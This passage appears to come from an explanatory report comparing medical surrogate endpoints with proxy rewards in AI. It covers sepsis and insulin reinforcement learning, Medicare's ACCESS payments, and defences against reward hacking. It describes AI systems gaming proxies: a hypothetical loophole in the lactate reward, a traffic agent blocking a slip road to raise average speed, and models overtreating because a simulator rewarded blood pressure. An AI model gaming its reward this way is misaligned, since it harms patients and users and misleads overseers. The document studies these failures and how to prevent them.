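Flecainide is the same molecule in every patient, and it can't learn new ways to reduce the count of premature beats, such as tampering with the heart monitor. Reinforcement learning is a search process that repeatedly adjusts a system and reinforces whatever raised the reward. If a system were rewarded for lowering a patient's average glucose reading, it might learn to dose insulin well, or it might learn to schedule the readings for hours when glucose is usually low.

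Doctors do search to some extent for treatments that improve a marker. CAST's doctors tried the drugs on each patient until one suppressed the abnormal beats, and ACCORD's doctors kept adjusting treatment. But CAST's doctors had only three drugs and a few doses to choose from, and two of the drugs still more than doubled the death rate. Optimising a proxy even slightly can therefore do great harm.

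CAST compared treatment with placebo, not weaker suppression with stronger, so it can't show how harm changes as optimisation gets stronger. There is some reason to suspect that harm would grow, because blocking sodium channels probably both suppressed the abnormal heartbeats and made re-entry possible. A drug chosen for stronger suppression might therefore also be more dangerous. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to several degrees of suppression and count the deaths at each. ACCORD and CHOIR each compared two targets, which is too few to show the shape of the relationship between treatment intensity and harm.

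In the first invented example in this section, screening 1,000 drugs instead of 20 made a harmful choice less likely, because the errors were random. In the second, the diabetes patient was eventually harmed by more optimisation, because each further gain in the proxy worsened something it left out. Real drug screening is closer to the first example, and an AI system with many possible actions is closer to the second. This similarity is the best reason to expect harm from AI systems to grow with optimisation, though it comes from a model and not from CAST.

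*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't tell in advance at what point optimisation will become harmful. A trained system never satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never fully captures what the developers intended. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can tell the harmless ones from the dangerous ones. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the turning point is near. For a narrow medical system, researchers could look for the turning point by measuring patients' outcomes at several levels of optimisation.

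How well the comparison with drugs holds depends largely on what an AI system can do. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim observes that people usually choose which actions a system can take based on their own understanding of cause and effect, so causal mistakes may not appear until someone deploys a system with more freedom. Manheim also thinks caution helps less with these mistakes than with regressional or extremal ones, because a system that tries to limit its side effects will predict them using the same faulty causal model.

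A program that only chooses insulin doses, within limits that doctors set, is fairly similar to a drug, and researchers could test it in an outcome trial. One that can also order tests, message patients and edit their records has many more ways to improve a reading without improving anyone's health. If either program keeps learning after its trial, the result applies only to the version researchers tested.

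## Which health markers do AI systems optimise today?

Researchers have used simulated patients to train AI systems to choose insulin doses, and old hospital records to train them to recommend intensive care treatment. These systems are trained to improve blood glucose, an organ-failure score or blood lactate. Most have never been used to treat a real patient. But since July 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, has paid organisations that manage chronic disease with software partly according to whether their patients' blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and HbA1c improve.

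### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with fluid through a drip and with *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, and too much fluid can fill the lungs. Doctors have to keep adjusting both treatments for days, which makes sepsis a natural problem for reinforcement learning.

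Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a system called SepsisAgent in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. They divided the records of 20,092 intensive care stays into four-hour steps. At each step, the system receives 42 facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure, and chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions.

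The system can't experiment on real patients, so the researchers first trained a simulator to predict how a patient's readings would change after a treatment. A small language model proposes several treatments, checks the simulator's prediction for each and picks one. The researchers trained this model on worked examples based on doctors' decisions, then with reinforcement learning on simulated patients.

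Survival is a poor guide to learning, even though it is the obvious thing to reward. Each record covers up to 72 hours, or 18 steps. With 25 possible actions at each step, there are about 10²⁵ possible courses of treatment, but the researchers have only about 20,000 examples. If a patient dies, the record doesn't show which of the 18 decisions was wrong. In *MEDR*, a paper on designing such rewards, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) describe survival as a sparse and delayed signal for this reason.

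Researchers therefore add smaller rewards along the way. SepsisAgent's depend on two markers. The *SOFA score* grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so it runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. *Lactate* builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, among other causes, and doctors usually worry when it exceeds 2 millimoles per litre. The reward for each step is:

step reward = −0.025 (only if SOFA is unchanged and above 0) − 0.125 × (rise in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(rise in lactate)

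A fall counts as a negative rise, so it earns reward. The function tanh is close to the change itself when the change is small, but it never exceeds 1. Over a whole course of treatment:

total reward = 15 for survival or −15 for death + all the step rewards − 10 for breaking sepsis guidelines

The system also loses 5 points if it keeps consulting the simulator without reaching a decision. The researchers then multiply the total by 0.1 and limit the result to between −2 and 2.

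With these weights, a 1-unit fall in lactate earns a reward of 1.5, about twelve times the reward for a one-point improvement in SOFA, the organ failure score.

Neither marker is a well-established surrogate for survival. In 2017 Harm-Jan de Grooth and colleagues compared treatments' effects on SOFA and on deaths across many randomised trials. The change in SOFA from the start of treatment explained only about a third of the variation in the effects on deaths. The evidence on lactate conflicts. In a 2010 Dutch trial of 348 patients, 34% of those whose doctors aimed to lower lactate died in hospital, compared with 44% of the others. But in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a 2019 trial of 424 patients with septic shock, 43% died when doctors aimed to lower lactate and 35% when they aimed to restore blood flow to the fingertips. Chance could explain either difference.

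### A loophole in the lactate reward

Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 7 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next five steps. After 24 hours it is back where it began, but the system has gained reward:

| Change in lactate | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One rise of 5 | −2 × tanh(5) | −2.0 |
| Five falls of 1 | 5 × 2 × tanh(1) | +7.6 |
| Whole cycle | | +5.6 |

In principle, the formula could therefore reward a system for letting patients deteriorate suddenly and then helping them recover slowly. Wu and colleagues don't report that SepsisAgent does this, and it may be unable to make lactate jump because it controls only fluid and vasopressor doses.

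The loophole exists because the researchers used tanh to keep lactate from outweighing survival. Without tanh, the jump would subtract 10 from the reward and the five falls would add 10, so the cycle would produce no net gain.

The cut-off at 2 limits what the system can gain from such cycles. The system earns 15 before scaling when a patient survives, so the step rewards can add at most 5 more, and a single cycle would reach that limit. The cut-off limits the gain less when the patient dies. Two cycles in 48 hours would raise the total from −15 to about −4, ignoring the small SOFA terms. Survival would still score much higher, but the penalty for a death would be far smaller than the researchers intended.

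A more practical worry is that the formula penalises a terrible deterioration barely more than a bad one. The penalty is 1.9 when lactate rises from 2 to 4 and 2.0 when it rises from 2 to 7, although a doctor would be much more alarmed by the second rise.

### How researchers test sepsis systems

Researchers have mostly tested these systems on past records, through *off-policy evaluation*. They ask how patients would have fared if the system had chosen the treatment, and answer by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have done. In the simplest version, each patient's weight is a product over all the steps:

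weight = product of (system's probability of the doctor's action ÷ doctors' probability of that action)

Small differences at each step multiply, so a few patients can decide the result. If the system is 20% more likely than the doctors to choose the recorded action at each of a patient's 18 steps, that patient gets a weight of about 27. If it is 20% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.02.

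Wu and colleagues compared SepsisAgent with the doctors on 725 stays that they had kept out of the training:

| | Doctors | SepsisAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of treatment | 5.06 | 10.01 |
| Decisions that followed the guidelines | 94.76% | 97.95% |
| Extreme underdosing | 0.35% | 0.08% |
| Extreme overdosing | 0.19% | 0.14% |

The estimated value comes from a more elaborate method that combines these weights with a model's predictions. This value is a sum of rewards over the whole stay, so doubling it doesn't mean halving deaths. The guideline figures are less impressive than they look because the training penalised breaches. The dosing figures are better evidence of safety because the researchers never trained the system on them, but they show only that the system avoids certain obvious mistakes.

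Even the survival reward is partly a surrogate, because the patients in the reinforcement learning stage are simulated and the simulator predicts whether each one survives. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the simulator assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. That accuracy is useful, but a system trained on these predictions could learn treatments that improve predicted survival without improving actual survival.

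Wu and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models access to the same simulator without any special training. The models tended to choose aggressive treatment that restored blood pressure quickly in the simulation, and overlooked the longer-term risks of too much fluid or vasopressor. With the simulator, the share of extreme overdoses rose from 2.18% to 2.87% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 1.57% to 1.72% for o3. Both are now old models, and adding a summary of the guidelines brought overdosing below its original level in all three. But nobody had trained the models to maximise blood pressure; they treated it as a goal because the simulator showed it improving.

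Other groups use similar markers. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) reward changes in SOFA and lactate with a formula of the same form. For patients on ventilators, they reward oxygen saturation between 94% and 98% and average blood pressure between 70 and 80. They report that mortality was 11.19% lower than under doctors' treatment for sepsis patients and 5.83% lower for ventilated patients, but these figures are also estimates from past records.

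The later *MEDR* paper, from the same group, warns that a reward for keeping blood pressure between 70 and 80 will probably encourage a system to raise the pressure directly. In its method, a language model writes many candidate reward functions, which score how close the patient's readings are to normal. The researchers choose among them partly by how well each correlates with survival and a stable SOFA score in past patients, which tests individual-level but not trial-level association.

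*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test for such systems, bases its reward on SOFA and subtracts a penalty for vasopressor use. It leaves lactate out of the reward and tracks it separately as a measure of safety. This seems the better use of lactate, because a system then earns no reward for lowering it without helping the patient.

### Insulin dosing in simulation

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to inject it or use a pump. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained AI systems to choose insulin doses in a simulator. The FDA had accepted the simulator's original version for testing insulin algorithms. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a slightly inaccurate glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the system receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the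 insulin dose.

The proxy reward was a risk score calculated from glucose. Pan and colleagues cite one developed by Boris Kovatchev and others:

risk = 10 × (1.509 × [(ln glucose)^1.084 − 5.381])²

The risk is zero at a glucose level of about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions, reaching 7.7 at either 70 or 180. The true reward was defined from the perspective of a patient with little money, using the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and emergency visits for low blood glucose.

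Larger models reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but they used more insulin. The extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per visit. Larger models therefore did better on the proxy reward but worse on the true reward.

The two goals do conflict here, but this is hardly a case of a marker failing the patient. By medical standards, the larger models may have been better. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, roughly three months' supply for many people, and plenty of patients would pay that much to avoid a seizure.

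The insulin experiment was one of nine in which Pan and colleagues paired a true reward with a flawed proxy. The others involved traffic, a pandemic and a video game. In five of the nine, optimising the proxy led to a low true reward, and in four of those the true reward dropped suddenly once the model reached a certain size. In the insulin experiment, the decline was gradual. More capable systems therefore don't always do worse on the true reward, but when they do, tests on smaller models may not reveal the problem in advance.

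Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator with the roles roughly reversed. Their proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. They compared the results with a *base policy*, an ordinary way of dosing insulin that was their starting point. Scores closer to zero are better:

| How the researchers obtained the system | True reward, in thousands |
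|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost proxy | −599.0 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | −43.4 |

The system trained to save money did about eight times worse than the base policy. The proxy had looked reasonable beforehand because it rose and fell with the true reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that giving slightly less insulin at each step can eventually take glucose far outside the healthy range.

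This failure is much clearer than the one in Pan and colleagues' experiment, and many patients who ration insulin because of its price have suffered something like it. But the "true" reward is still calculated from simulated glucose. The simulator doesn't model heart attacks or kidney failure, so neither experiment can show whether better glucose control would help patients live longer.

Patients already use pumps that adjust insulin automatically, though most rely on conventional control algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. Researchers usually judge these pumps by a marker, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In a six-month randomised trial of 168 people, published in 2019, one pump raised that share from 61% to 71%, while the control group's share stayed at 59%. The trial was too small and short to measure the complications that patients fear most.

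### Medicare's ACCESS model

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began ACCESS, a ten-year experiment in paying for chronic care, on 5 July 2026. Medicare normally pays for individual services, such as a visit or a test. Under ACCESS, it pays organisations a fixed yearly amount to manage a patient's condition, and they earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach set targets.

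The organisations don't have to use AI, but CMS expects many of them to. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes both clinicians who use AI tools and software that delivers treatment itself under a clinician's supervision. An organisation will prefer whichever software gets more patients to their targets, so the payments could lead organisations to choose software that is good at improving markers, even if nobody trained it to do so.

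CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* covers the period to the end of 2027. The consultancy Milliman lists the yearly payments per patient:

| Track | What patients have to improve or control | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic disease | Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol, weight, HbA1c | $360 | $180 |
| Established heart, kidney and metabolic disease | The same four markers | $420 | $210 |
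| Muscle and joint pain | Pain and ability to function | $180 | none |
| Depression and anxiety | Symptoms | $180 | $90 |

The last two tracks pay for outcomes that patients want for their own sake, such as less pain. Organisations measure these with questionnaires, which patients may answer too favourably if they like the people treating them. CMS forbids organisations from changing the wording or preselecting answers.

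In the heart and metabolic tracks, the targets are markers. One example from CMS is a fall of 10 points in systolic blood pressure, or a final reading below 130/80. The woman whose pressure fell from 160 to 140 would meet that target. She would also meet it if her pressure had fallen only to 150, although 140 would probably protect her better against a stroke.

CMS pays up to half of the yearly amount during the year and withholds the rest until it knows the results. In the first year, an organisation earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. Below that, payment falls in proportion, so an organisation with 40% of patients on target earns 80%. CMS never deducts more than half, though it may expel an organisation that does badly. It can also deduct money if more than 10% of patients get certain overlapping services elsewhere, but it applies only the larger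 of the two deductions.

Meeting every target is harder than meeting one. If a patient had to meet four targets and the chances of meeting each were independent, the organisation would need an 84% success rate on each target for half of its patients to meet all four.

These rules make some patients much more valuable than others. Take an organisation with 1,000 patients on the $360 track. If between 250 and 500 of them are on target, each additional success brings in:

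$360,000 ÷ 500 = $720

An extra success doesn't change the payment above 500 or below 250. The organisation has most to gain from patients who are just short of their targets, and may neglect someone with very high blood pressure who also has three other targets to meet. Medicare pays for medicines separately, so adding another drug could help an organisation reach a target at little cost to itself.

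In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, CMS officials Sutton and Shiff (2025) call blood pressure, weight, HbA1c and cholesterol "leading health indicators" and argue that organisations will succeed by keeping people healthy. Their argument is reasonable for blood pressure and LDL, but weaker for HbA1c, given the results of the diabetes trials. Paying for lower blood pressure is probably better than paying for more appointments. But none of the payment depends on how many patients have a heart attack or a stroke, or die.

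CMS has included several safeguards:

- A physician at each organisation is responsible for the quality of care.
- CMS looks for signs of excessive treatment, and can remove an organisation that persistently overtreats patients. ACCORD showed why this matters.
- People with severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease or moderate to severe dementia can't join the heart and metabolic tracks, nor can frail people over 80.
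- Blood pressure readings have to come straight from an approved cuff, as an average of at least three, and CMS can audit any result. Patients may report their own weight from a home scale.

CMS also plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are. CMS may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group that continues with ordinary Medicare, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

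The control group could be the most useful of these measures. People often join a programme when their readings are unusually high, and some of those readings would fall anyway. Without a control group, organisations would get credit for that fall. With enough patients, CMS could also compare strokes and deaths between the two groups. Suppose 1% of patients have a stroke each year and the programme lowers blood pressure enough to prevent 27% of strokes. By the standard sample-size formula, CMS would need to follow about 18,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

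Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA can also let manufacturers supply digital devices to ACCESS organisations before it has authorised them for sale, while the manufacturers collect data on safety and performance. Patients have to give special consent. If those data consist mainly of the markers that ACCESS pays for, they will contain little information about off-target effects.

Critics have focused on how ACCESS affects providers. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* reports concerns that payments don't vary with how ill the patient is and that the reporting rules are strict. A flat payment gives organisations a reason to prefer healthier patients. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the systems to handle it, citing ACCESS as one example.

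There are no results yet, because the first patients won't complete their twelve months until July 2027, but CMS is already expanding the model. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it will cover chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorder and quitting tobacco. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) describes the expansion as rapid and reports that officials hope other insurers will adopt similar payments. *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (NCPA, 2026), a notice from a pharmacists' association, reports that CMS was writing to Medicare patients in November to explain the model.

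### Markers that AI produces

AI can also produce the marker itself. The best-established example is in MASH, a disease in which fat and inflammation scar the liver. MASH can take decades to cause liver failure, so drug trials usually compare liver biopsies taken before and after treatment. Pathologists grade the fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring under a microscope, but they often disagree.

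AIM-MASH, developed by PathAI, grades images of the same samples, and a pathologist then reviews its result. The European Medicines Agency accepted it for use in MASH trials in March 2025, and the FDA followed in December. The program gives the same image the same grade every time. This removes one source of random error, so a trial may need fewer patients to detect a drug's effect on the liver.

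AIM-MASH's grades stand in for a pathologist's judgement of the biopsy, which stands in for liver failure and death. If liver scarring were a poor guide to what a drug does for patients, measuring it more consistently wouldn't make it a better surrogate. The program could also introduce a new kind of error. If a drug changed the look of liver tissue in a way that was absent from the training images, the program could misgrade most of the treated patients in the same direction. Random disagreement between pathologists is less dangerous because it affects the treated and control groups alike.

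Other models predict a patient's future health directly from scans, blood tests or records. Even if such a prediction was accurate in past patients, it may not respond correctly to a new treatment, so accuracy alone does not justify using it as a trial endpoint.

In a hypothetical example, a model sorts 1,000 patients into a high-risk group of 400 and a low-risk group of 600. It correctly predicts that 20% of the high-risk group and 5% of the low-risk group will die, a total of 110 deaths. A drug then moves 200 patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, so the model predicts only 80 deaths. If the drug changed only a sign of the disease, not the disease itself, 110 patients will still die, and the death rate in the low-risk group will be 8.75% instead of 5%. A trial that used the model's prediction as its endpoint would not detect this.

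A count of premature heartbeats has the same weakness, but doctors can ask what causes the beats and what else a drug might do to the heart. Those questions are much harder to answer for a model that combines thousands of image features. The model may also have learned from clues unrelated to biology, such as which scanner a hospital used. Researchers would need to test its prediction across several trials, as they would for any other surrogate.

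### An AI tool tested in a randomised trial

AI for reading mammograms has better evidence than any of the sepsis or insulin systems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

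The trial followed the women for two years to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Many of these are cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous than those it finds. Their number is therefore closer to what matters to patients than the number of cancers found at screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
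| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI did not increase false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main purpose was to test whether using AI to save radiologists' time would cause many more cancers to be missed, and it gives good evidence that it didn't.

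The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is less conclusive than it looks, because most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than having fewer afterwards. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share would still have risen to 78.4%. Altogether, doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group, though the two groups should have had about the same number to begin with. Some of the extra cancers were probably ones that would have appeared later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and those women had treatment they didn't need. The trial can't yet show how many of each there were, or whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

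## Which safeguards from drug trials carry over to AI?

The Swedish mammography trial shows that researchers can test an AI tool much as they would a drug. Most developers release or update their systems on weaker evidence, usually a score that they hope will track what users or patients want. Drug regulators also rely on markers, and they have built up safeguards against being misled by them. AI researchers have borrowed some of these safeguards and reinvented others.

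### Testing a score across many changes

Companies that build products on language models change those products constantly, for example by rewording the instructions or switching to a newer model. Before releasing a change, a team usually runs an *offline evaluation*, in which the product completes a fixed set of tasks and another language model often grades the answers. An *A/B test* is slower but more reliable. The company gives the new version to randomly chosen users and the old one to the rest, then compares the results, as in a randomised trial.

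*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Schultzberg of Spotify (2026), works out when a team can safely skip the A/B test. The answer depends on trial-level surrogacy, with each past change treated as a drug trial. Teams often check whether the automatic grader agrees with human graders, but they also need to check whether the changes that raised the offline score most helped users most. Schultzberg proves that a score can meet Prentice's condition within every past test and still be useless for predicting whether the next change will help.

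The paper's main example is an invented customer-support program. The offline score is the share of replies that resolve a problem correctly. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is really solved, without a transfer to a human or another complaint within seven days. From 200 past changes, the team estimates how the two effects go together. In percentage points, the example's figures give:

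expected effect on customers = 0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5)

The true effects scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The team chooses an acceptable risk of error, here 10%, and follows a simple rule:

- ship the change if the chance that it fails to help customers is at most 10%, which takes an offline gain of at least 2.94 points
- kill it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, which takes an offline fall of at least 3.02 points
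- run an A/B test in all other cases

The threshold for shipping applies Burzykowski and Buyse's surrogate threshold effect to AI. Although the true R² in this example is 0.6, which many cancer surrogates don't reach, the team can ship only 14% of changes and reject only 6% without an A/B test. It has to test the other 80%.

Measurement noise can make a good score look poor. In the example, real differences between changes account for 80% of the variation in measured offline effects and 50% of the variation in A/B results. The rest is chance. The R² that the team would calculate from its records is therefore:

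0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that relied on the uncorrected 0.24 might abandon a useful score. Schultzberg subtracts the known amount of noise before calculating R². Noise may also explain some of the low correlations in surveys of cancer surrogates, if the trials were small and researchers didn't correct for it.

The correction can't remove a grader's bias. In Schultzberg's example, the new version's writing style makes the grader 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a correct answer, so a real improvement of 2 points looks like a fall of 0.25 points. Adding more tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

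Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real headline changes from Upworthy, a website that had shown readers different headlines at random. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often they clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. To ship without an A/B test, a new headline would have had to score 134 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the rule required a test for every one. The score was a strange choice, since a clear headline may attract fewer clicks than a teasing one. It is reassuring that the rule approved nothing on weak evidence, but we can learn little from this example about how it would work with better scores.

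The method assumes that the next change will resemble the earlier ones, and surrogates in medicine have the same weakness. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group in which the score was a worse guide. The estimated R² was about right, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, well above the intended limit of 10%. Pooling different kinds of change can also create a correlation that is absent within each kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the score has an R² of 0, but the R² is 0.81 when they are pooled. This is a good reason to validate a score separately for each kind of change, as the FDA's advisers did for each class of blood-pressure drug.

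Two further limits matter more in medicine than in customer support. Few hospitals will ever have outcome results for 200 earlier versions of a system. The rule also limits how often a shipped change does harm, but not how much harm it does. A company can accept a 10% chance of making its support program slightly worse, but nobody should accept that chance of causing patient deaths, as flecainide did.

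### Auditing decisions that rest on the score

Once a team ships high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it stops collecting the results that would show whether the score still predicts what helps users. It tests only changes with middling scores. If very large gains in the score start to coincide with harm to users, perhaps because a system has learned to exploit the grader's flaws, those tests will look almost normal.

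Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes each period and ships about 19 untested. From the seventh period on, changes helped users less the further their true offline gain exceeded 2 points. The share of shipped changes that failed to help rose to 31%, three times the promised limit. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to run A/B tests on some of the changes that the team would otherwise ship untested, chosen at random so that they are typical of the rest. When the team tested 40% of these changes, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began, and the team then went back to testing every change. The number of unhelpful changes shipped after the problem began fell from 59 to 23 per run.

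Drug regulators don't require outcome trials for a random sample of the drugs that received regular approval based on surrogates. If the FDA did, it could catch harmful drugs and learn how often surrogates mislead.

### Staying close to accepted practice

Prescribing a drug from a familiar class at a familiar dose is usually safer than prescribing something new. AI researchers have applied the same idea by penalising systems for departing from familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the task. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy leads to. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does.

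Their traffic simulation shows how this can happen. In normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. A system that controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed learned to block the slip road, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage never moved. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in normal traffic did not reveal the problem.

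Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a system for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. The system maximises:

proxy reward − λ × √(χ² divergence)

The *χ² divergence* measures how far the system's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when the system makes a rare situation common. If glucose is dangerously low 1% of the time under the base policy, the divergence is about 0.8 when the new system raises that to 10%, and about 24 when it raises it to 50%. The weight λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty.

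The penalty worked well in the insulin simulator, where training on the cost proxy alone had badly harmed the simulated patients. With the penalty, the health score was −47.6, compared with −72.6 for the base policy and −43.4 for a system trained directly on health. A more common penalty, which compares only the doses chosen at each step, did no better than the base policy (−74.8) because slightly low doses can add up.

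Designers could not count on doing as well in practice. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which designers normally don't know. Liu, Sun and Zheng's method assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy, and trains the system to do well under the worst reward consistent with that correlation. The resulting systems had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' systems, as expected, since they were trained for that. Someone still has to guess the correlation, and Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so.

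Another approach is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), a judge compares a record of behaviour from a system trained on the proxy with one from a reference policy and picks the better one. An algorithm then learns a correction to add to the proxy, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the proxy had overrated. The system trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats. In four simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, systems trained on the corrected rewards did better than the reference policies, and the method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried.

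The judge in these experiments was a computer that had access to the true reward and made only occasional random errors. A doctor comparing two patients' glucose records would not know who will have kidney failure in twenty years. The repair was also incomplete in the insulin task, where results eventually got worse when the researchers trained a system on the repaired reward for longer than usual.

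### When accepted practice is the danger

In 1988 a system that stayed close to accepted practice would have prescribed flecainide. Suppose its designers had used cardiologists' prescriptions as the base policy, and that cardiologists gave a drug to 90% of patients with frequent premature beats. The χ² divergence from that policy would be 0.11 for a system that treated all such patients and 9 for one that treated none. A penalty on this divergence would therefore have discouraged the safer choice, treating no one, far more strongly than treating everyone. Laidlaw and colleagues' method aims to do no worse than the base policy, which does not protect patients when the base policy itself doubles the death rate.

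Reward repair is less tied to accepted practice, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that it worked even with a random reference policy. But it depends on what the judges can see. For example, cardiologists might have compared pairs of CAST patients after a year, one on a drug and one on placebo, and preferred the one who survived, or the one with fewer premature beats if both did. If 90% of patients survived on the drug and 95% on placebo, both patients would be alive in about 86% of pairs, and the one on the drug would have fewer premature beats. In another 4.5%, only the patient on the drug would be alive. The cardiologists would therefore prefer the drug's result in about 90% of pairs, even though the drug increased deaths.

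Their choices would show that death is worse than premature heartbeats but not how much worse, so a repaired reward could agree with every choice and still favour the drug. Someone had to count the deaths in each group to discover the harm.

### Rewards learned from doctors' notes

Medicine also responds to a bad marker by measuring something closer to what patients want. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) try this for sepsis in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They learn the system's reward from discharge summaries, the accounts doctors write when a hospital stay ends, instead of rewarding it for changes in SOFA and lactate.

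A language model read the summaries and graded each stay from 1 to 5. A 1 is for a sudden, potentially preventable death, a 2 is for death after a long or largely irreversible decline, and a 3 is for survival with severe lasting damage or discharge to hospice care. A 5 is for a good recovery. Three clinicians also graded 150 of the summaries, and the model's grades matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's. The researchers then trained a reward function on 25,370 intensive care stays so that stays with higher grades would tend to earn more reward.

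The new reward tracked recovery better than the usual one. Its correlation with days alive and free of organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.30 for a reward based on SOFA and lactate. It was slightly less closely related to survival (0.57 against 0.63), which seems a reasonable trade-off if patients care about how they recover as well as whether they survive.

It is less clear whether a system trained on this reward would treat patients better. Tan and colleagues found that patients did better when their doctors happened to treat them as the system would have. Those patients also received less fluid and fewer vasopressors. But doctors give the most treatment to the sickest patients, so the recommendations of a system that favors little treatment will differ most from the care those patients received. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but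 acknowledge that other differences may remain.

The grades capture some of what patients want for its own sake, such as going home and doing without a ventilator, but they reflect doctors' judgments rather than patients' own. Every survivor ranks above everyone who died, so the reward cannot reflect the preferences of a patient who would rather die than depend on machines permanently. A single scale also cannot suit patients who disagree about such trade-offs as widely as Stevenson's heart failure patients did. Discharge summaries don't cover what happens after patients leave the hospital, so asking patients or their families six months later would give a better idea of whether the treatment had been worth it.

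Doctors' beliefs can also affect the reward. The grading instructions include effective treatment and the control of complications. A cardiologist in 1988 might well have written in the summary that flecainide had controlled a patient's arrhythmia, and a language model would probably have counted this as a success even if the patient died at home a month later, because the summary would not include the death.

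Another way to improve the objective is to use many measures and hold some back for testing. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose judging a system by a collection of requirements, each with its own pass mark. Exceeding one pass mark earns no extra credit, so it can't make up for failing another. Developers would train the system on some requirements and test it on others it has never encountered. For an insulin program, they might train on the share of time glucose stays in range, then test on severe hypoglycaemia and hospital admissions.

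This resembles the way drug trials record side effects as well as the main outcome, and it would probably catch many failures. The paper's formal guarantee is much harder to use. To estimate, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse a system does on unfamiliar requirements, the simplest method needs:

8 × ln(4 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 3,500 new requirements

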